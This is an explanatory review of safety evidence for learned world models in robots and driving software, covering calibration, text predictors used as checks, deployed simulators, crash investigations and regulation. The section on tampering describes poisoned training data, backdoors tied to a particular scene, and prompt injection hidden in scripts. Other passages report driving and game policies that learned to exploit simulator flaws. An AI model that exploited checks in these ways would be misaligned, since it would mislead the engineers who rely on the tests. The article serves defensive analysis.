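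The risk estimates in deployed safeguards are much rougher. When Shan and colleagues trained one version of Safe-Guard three times, the best threshold for rejecting a batch was 0.40 in one run, 0.05 in another and 0.10 in the third. An estimate of 0.2 would therefore count as safe in the first run and dangerous in the other two. All three trained models were accurate once each had its own threshold, so developers should treat the estimate as a score and set the threshold again after every retraining.

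SAFER's risk estimates had a similar fault. The median estimate stayed below 0.02 before SAFER's own collisions. Yet two seconds before impact, the risk head had an 89% chance of ranking a stretch of driving that ended in a collision as riskier than one that didn't. A much lower threshold might have given useful warnings, but Qu and colleagues did not test one.

Even perfect calibration on average doesn't protect a planner. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 plans a 1% risk of collision, when ten are certain to crash and the other 990 are safe. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of the plans crash. But if those ten are the fastest, a planner that prefers speed will choose one of them. Calibration tests therefore need to use the plans that the planner selects.

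### A predictor that expects success

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studied text-based world models used only as a safety check. Each model predicts what a computer would display after a command and whether the command would succeed, and an agent can use the prediction to decide whether to run the command. In one example, a clean-up script relied on a setting, and the model predicted the outcome as if the setting were there. It was missing on the real machine, so the script would have deleted system files instead of leftovers from a build.

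The researchers wrote prompts for 700 short scripts that were meant to be hard to predict, ran the scripts in an isolated environment, and compared the results with two models' predictions. The better model, Qwen-AgentWorld, correctly predicted the exit code, which indicates whether a script succeeded or failed, 91% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right 87% of the time, because 612 of the scripts finished normally.

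| What really happened | Scripts | Qwen-AgentWorld correct | Code World Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Ended in an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

Both models did worst on the cases that a safety check is meant to catch. There were only 13 ordinary errors, so those percentages are imprecise, but the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory show the same pattern. On scripts designed to test estimates of running time, the models underestimated it in 95% of cases.

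These figures don't directly measure video models, but they are still relevant because video models trained mostly on successful recordings also tend to show failures as successes. Anyone using a predictor as a check should report its accuracy on harmful actions separately, since a high overall score may mean only that most actions are harmless. For computer commands, a better option is to run the command on an isolated copy of the machine, as the researchers did, but nobody can make such a copy of a kitchen with people in it.

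### Tampering with a world model

An attacker could also cause these errors on purpose. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, points out that a fault in a robot's perception can spread to its plans and movements. With a world model, the effect depends on which part the attacker changes.

Altered training data can teach a world model a false rule, such as that passing very close to a person is harmless. Liu and colleagues warn that if developers use the model to generate practice data, the false rule can spread to policies that were not trained on the altered recordings. An uncertainty penalty may not help, because all the networks in an ensemble learn from the same recordings and will make the same error. Some alterations affect the model only when a particular object or scene appears, so it can pass ordinary tests. Developers can reduce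 the risk by keeping records of where their data came from.

False *observations* give the model a wrong starting point. Comparing readings from different kinds of sensors makes them easier to detect. Driving models may also take in *scene conditions*, such as a road layout, and a false layout changes how the imagined traffic moves. If someone alters the *actions*, the robot may carry out a different movement from the one in the rollout. A check just before the motors can catch this change, which an earlier check would miss.

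Imgrund and colleagues describe research on attacking world models as at an early stage. An experiment by Shan and colleagues involved no attacker, but it gives some idea of how much a safeguard depends on each input. They replaced one of Safe-Guard's inputs with the same kind of input from an unrelated case. Safe-Guard detected 94% of hazards with the correct inputs, 41% with the wrong commands, 72% with the wrong joint positions, and 78% with the wrong imagined pictures. The replacements were arbitrary, so a deliberate attacker could presumably choose more damaging ones.

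The textual models that Imgrund and colleagues tested in *False Prophets* held up better against one well-known attack, in which a script contains text that tries to give the model new instructions. Qwen-AgentWorld still predicted the exact output 96% of the time, and Code World Model 55%. But Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the output correctly for only 5% of scripts whose results depended on outside conditions, such as the state of a network. Better training may fix the vulnerability to inserted instructions, but it cannot supply facts about a machine that the model has no way to observe.

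### Protection that needs no prediction

The strongest protection against a shared error is a safeguard that doesn't use the world model. A pressure-sensitive bumper or a laser scanner wired directly to the brakes will respond to a person whether or not the model has represented them. But such sensors have limits. In the staged trials on the real arm, 19 of 60 runs were still dangerous with a collision check using a depth camera, compared with six with Safe-Guard. It makes sense to use both, the learned check to detect slips and spills and the simple one to guard against contact.

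Physical limits work even when no sensor can detect the danger. Suppose the robot's brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond and then slow it by 1 metre per second every second. At 1 metre per second it needs 0.6 metres to stop, so it would hit a worker who appears 0.3 metres ahead. At 0.6 metres per second it needs only 0.24 metres. Limiting the robot to that speed near any curtain would protect this worker even if the robot had not predicted that she was there, though it would also slow deliveries. Limiting the force of the motors would reduce the harm if she were standing even closer.

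An emergency stop button lets people intervene, and it should cut the power without going through the software that made the mistake. It suits dangers that build up slowly, such as a robot drifting off its route. It would not have helped the worker behind the curtain, because nobody would have had time to press it.

Stopping can itself cause harm if a robot is carrying something heavy or hot, or if a car is in fast traffic. In WAtcher's 400 simulated trials with the earlier version of Safe-Guard, two hazardous events began while the robot was retreating or stopped. Engineers therefore have to test stopping as they would any other action, including with a full load.

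## What systems in use show

Developers have used video world models to build software that drives cars on public roads. Some systems run the model on the machine, while for others developers used it only to train the policy or generate tests.

Models that run on the machine are mostly still at the demonstration stage. In January 2026 the robot maker 1X described a system that generates a video of its humanoid, NEO, doing a task. A second network then works out which movements would produce that video. If the video shows the hand passing through a cupboard door, the second network has to find movements for something the robot can't physically do.

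### A driving policy trained in generated video

The company comma.ai sells a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. Its software, openpilot, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The March 2026 release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe the software's first driving policy trained entirely in a learned simulator. As far as comma knows, no other company had shipped such a robotics agent to real users.

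*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a driving policy that only imitates recordings of human drivers slowly drifts off course. The policy makes small errors, which take the car to positions that the recordings do not cover. It has to practise recovering from its own mistakes, which would be costly and impractical on real roads.

comma's older simulator used *re-projection*. Like PilotNet's simulator, it shifted recorded images to show a new viewpoint, but it estimated how far away everything was instead of treating the world as flat. Nothing in the scene could react, so a neighbouring car would carry on as before even if the simulated car swerved towards it. Reflections and lights looked wrong at night, and the simulated car usually had to stay within four metres of the recorded path. The policy also learned to exploit the distortions, as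 PilotNet had.

comma replaced this simulator in two stages. In 2025, version 0.10 used a world model to work out what the car should do, but still trained on re-projected images. In version 0.11, the world model generates the images as well.

Its dynamics network has two billion parameters and learned from about 42,000 hours of driving video. Each simulation starts with two seconds of video from a real drive. The model also receives one second of video from later in the same drive, and generates up to seven seconds in between, at five frames per second. The policy chooses the steering and acceleration, and the software adds disturbances such as delayed steering so that the policy has something to correct. The world model also plans how to get the car back to where the human driver ended up. The policy can't see the later video, but it learns to predict the actions in that plan.

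Goff and colleagues call the use of later video *future anchoring*. They demonstrate it by pushing the simulated car half a metre to the left and letting the model steer it back. Without an anchor, the model has the same weakness as a policy trained only by imitation, because it also learned its plans from human driving.

Anchoring can also change simulated events to fit the recorded future. In one of Goff and colleagues' examples, a traffic light turns green because the real car later drove on. This may be harmless, since the policy still sees a green light before it goes. But most recorded drives presumably ended safely, so most simulated mistakes will end in a recovery. The policy can learn to return to its lane but probably gets little experience of mistakes that nobody could recover from.

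### Does a learned simulator stop the cheating?

With the older simulator, comma's engineers could reduce cheating by writing more rules for the simulator or by restricting the information the policy could represent. Both methods made the policy harder to improve. *openpilot 0.11* argues that more data and computation make a learned simulator more accurate, and that a policy "won't cheat" as long as it is smaller than the simulator.

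The claim about size is doubtful. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom policy was far smaller than its world model and still learned to exploit the model's flaws. A small network may be unable to represent a whole world, but it can still learn a useful exploit because exploits can be very simple.

comma's training method may offer better protection than the policy's size. The policy copies a plan and does not search for the behaviour with the highest score, so it has less reason to seek out errors that favour it. Copying doesn't remove the risk, however, because a policy can still use visual faults to guess the right answer.

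The engineers also train the world model on noisy inputs so that it better handles errors in its own earlier frames. To check that the model follows commands, they tell the simulated car to move sideways or change speed, and a separate network estimates from the video how far the car moved.

The reported results are encouraging but provide little evidence about accidents. The older simulator could handle only small changes in speed, and policies trained in it did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on the highway. In simulated tests on an empty highway, the new policy did better from several starting speeds. It also reacts better to parked cars, according to comma. The company's usage data show that drivers using early builds now prefer the policy's speed control to openpilot's adaptive cruise control.

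That preference is evidence from real roads, but it measures what drivers like. Someone might prefer a car that brakes less often even if it sometimes brakes too little. The release gives no rates of collisions, near misses or emergency interventions by drivers.

openpilot also has safety checks that compare quantities with fixed thresholds and do not depend on the world model. A limit of this kind can prevent a violent turn of the wheel, but it can't tell that a gentle turn leads into a parked car.

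### Worlds built for testing

In February, the driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Further training taught it to generate lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers) as well as camera images.

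Waymo's engineers can control how the simulated car drives, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or change the scene by describing the change in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

The lidar distances to the elephant matter more than its appearance. If the model places the animal five metres too far away, a car travelling at 15 metres per second would seem to have an extra third of a second to react, so a policy that brakes too late could pass the test.

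Waymo also uses the model to replay real drives with different actions, for example to check whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. This is useful because an overcautious car can hold up traffic. But if a simulated cyclist always brakes in time, going ahead will look safer than it is. Engineers can specify how the cyclist behaves, so they could test one who doesn't brake, but only if they anticipate that case.

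Waymo's announcement does not make entirely clear whether the model trains the company's driving software or only tests it. Waymo describes the software as "mastering complex scenarios" in virtual worlds, but also calls the simulations a safety benchmark. The announcement includes no measurements of how closely the model's predictions match real drives.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a system that divides the work between two programs. After each action by the driving policy, AlpaSim updates the positions of the car and other road users. OmniDreams then generates the camera images, and the policy responds to them. AlpaSim tracks the scene's geometry, so testers can check for a collision without relying on the video.

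The policy still depends on the generated images. If OmniDreams omits a pedestrian who is present in AlpaSim, a good policy may hit her and fail the test. A poor policy may pass if OmniDreams shows her more clearly than a real camera would. NVIDIA points out that generated video can show a right turn where the recorded car went straight. This is valuable, but there is no recording of the turn to check the video against.

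Some developers intend to use the same simulator for both training and testing. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) presents a driving model for both purposes. The model can create a scene from nothing, continue a recording or edit part of one. In October 2025 Tesla described a learned simulator that generates the views from all of a car's cameras and serves both purposes. If such a simulator wrongly shows cars stopping quickly on ice, a policy that learned this error in training would pass a test that contains the same error.

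### Genie 4 and a plan written in captions

Genie 4 is a general-purpose model that generates interactive worlds from text or pictures. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives its release date as 27 October 2026. Google DeepMind's own *Genie 4* page warns that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer simulations, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around. Popular AI illustrates this with someone who turns back towards a castle and finds an extra tower.

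The model supports about a minute of continuous interaction. A robot moving at 1 metre per second could cover 60 metres in that time, enough for a short delivery but not for a working day. Drift could make the simulation misleading even within that minute, because a simulated worker might disappear while the robot is looking away.

Google DeepMind also describes modeling complex interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved research problem. This limits tests of shared spaces, where a robot and a person may both step in the same direction to avoid each other. Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, so a developer can't rely on it to copy a particular warehouse.

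In one robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed, multi-step plan for completing a task. Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Google DeepMind says this "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but presents it as an early exploration and gives no success rate or comparison with a real robot.

An engineer could use such a video to notice that a plan has the robot put a cup in a cupboard before opening it. The video would be much less useful for checking whether the gripper holds the cup firmly enough, because the captions contain no motor commands. A caption like "place the cup on the shelf" also describes the intended result, so Genie 4 may show the cup on the shelf only because that result is in the caption. To test the plan properly, researchers would have to run the same steps on a robot and compare the outcomes.

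### Crashes with no clear cause

In September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating comma's device over five crashes that killed three people. The device is in more than 30,000 vehicles, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma's self-driving kit after a string of crashes*. An investigation does not show that the device caused the crashes, and any fault in the device might not come from its world model.

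To link a crash to the simulator, investigators would first need to know which version of openpilot the car was running, because older versions were trained differently. They would then have to rule out other causes, such as a dirty camera, weak brakes or an inattentive driver. If the policy caused the crash, they would need the training rollouts to see whether it had learned the mistake from a false prediction. The most convincing test would be to correct the prediction, retrain the policy and see whether the mistake disappeared.

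Wang and colleagues propose tracing a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information became wrong. If the world model correctly predicted a collision but the planner did not use the prediction, the fault lies in planning. They advise leaving the cause unresolved when the evidence can't identify that stage. This is sensible, but it means that failures caused by the world model may never be recorded as such in the statistics.

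Waymo has full access to its own data, but its software fixes have not always solved the problem, as Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*. This does not show that Waymo's simulator was at fault, but it does show that a fix is weak evidence that engineers have found the whole cause.

For these reasons, a lack of crashes traced to world models would be weak evidence that they are safe. There are also still few machines to check for such crashes, and a short record can't rule out rare accidents. Waymo's cars had already driven nearly 200 million miles when the company announced its world model, so most of those miles may not be relevant to the model's safety.

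Companies also keep most of their logs and training data private. An error in a test generator is especially hard to discover after a crash, because it affects the decision to release the software and leaves no record in the car. Investigators could examine every recording from the crash without learning that a generated test had failed to show the hazard months earlier.

### What regulators ask of virtual tests

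UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in their lane, allows manufacturers to use simulation as part of their safety evidence. They must show what the tool can cover, that it is valid for the scenario being tested, and how well its results agree with physical tests. This is stricter than requiring a good average score, because a simulator that predicts braking accurately on dry roads may be wrong on ice.

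The UN's guidelines for validating automated driving set out a broader *credibility assessment* for simulations. Assessors consider what a simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and conditions under review. The guidelines combine simulation with tests on tracks and real roads, audits of the manufacturer, and monitoring after release. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles include a similar assessment.

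These requirements are difficult to meet for the events that make generative simulators most attractive. Waymo can simulate an encounter with an elephant, which it has hardly any chance of recording, but it would have just as much trouble arranging a physical test. A developer could check parts of the simulation separately, such as the braking distance and the lidar returns from a large soft object. Those checks would provide useful evidence, but they wouldn't show how the animal would move.

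A simulator used only to train the policy may also receive much less attention under these rules, because credibility assessments concern simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence. Regulators would then have to find the simulator's mistakes by testing the policy, even if the developer knew where the simulator's predictions were weak.

The UN approval system doesn't apply in the United States, where manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. A company can release automated driving software there without first passing a federal test of its simulator. Investigations such as the one into comma's device usually begin after something has gone wrong.

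### The evidence that is hardest to find

Wang and colleagues divide safety evidence into four levels. A driving system might supply the following examples.

| Level | What it tests | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether predictions are correct | Does the generated car move one metre left when told to? |
| Planning | Whether errors change decisions | Does the model rank braking above swerving when braking is safer? |
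| Behaviour | What happens when the system acts | How often does the car hit something or come too close? |
| Operational | Whether safety lasts in changing conditions | Do accidents become more common after an update or with a damaged sensor? |

comma's tests of image quality and steering commands provide model-level evidence. Its usage data come from ordinary driving, but they measure preference and not safety. A taxi company's accident record provides stronger evidence about the whole car, but can't show how much a world model contributed to it.

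Evidence from systems in use seems to be the scarcest kind. Wang and colleagues found that most studies examine one warning system, one switch to a backup controller or one release. They found few direct studies of systems over a long period, and identified repeated updates as the largest gap in this evidence. An update can change a model's predictions, which plans it ranks highest and the right threshold for a warning at the same time.

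They recommend testing each new version on the same fixed cases as the old one, and on any newly discovered hazards. The new version should first run without control of the machine, so that engineers can compare its decisions with what actually happens. If a release goes wrong and engineers restore the old software, it has to work with the current sensors, warnings and backup controller.
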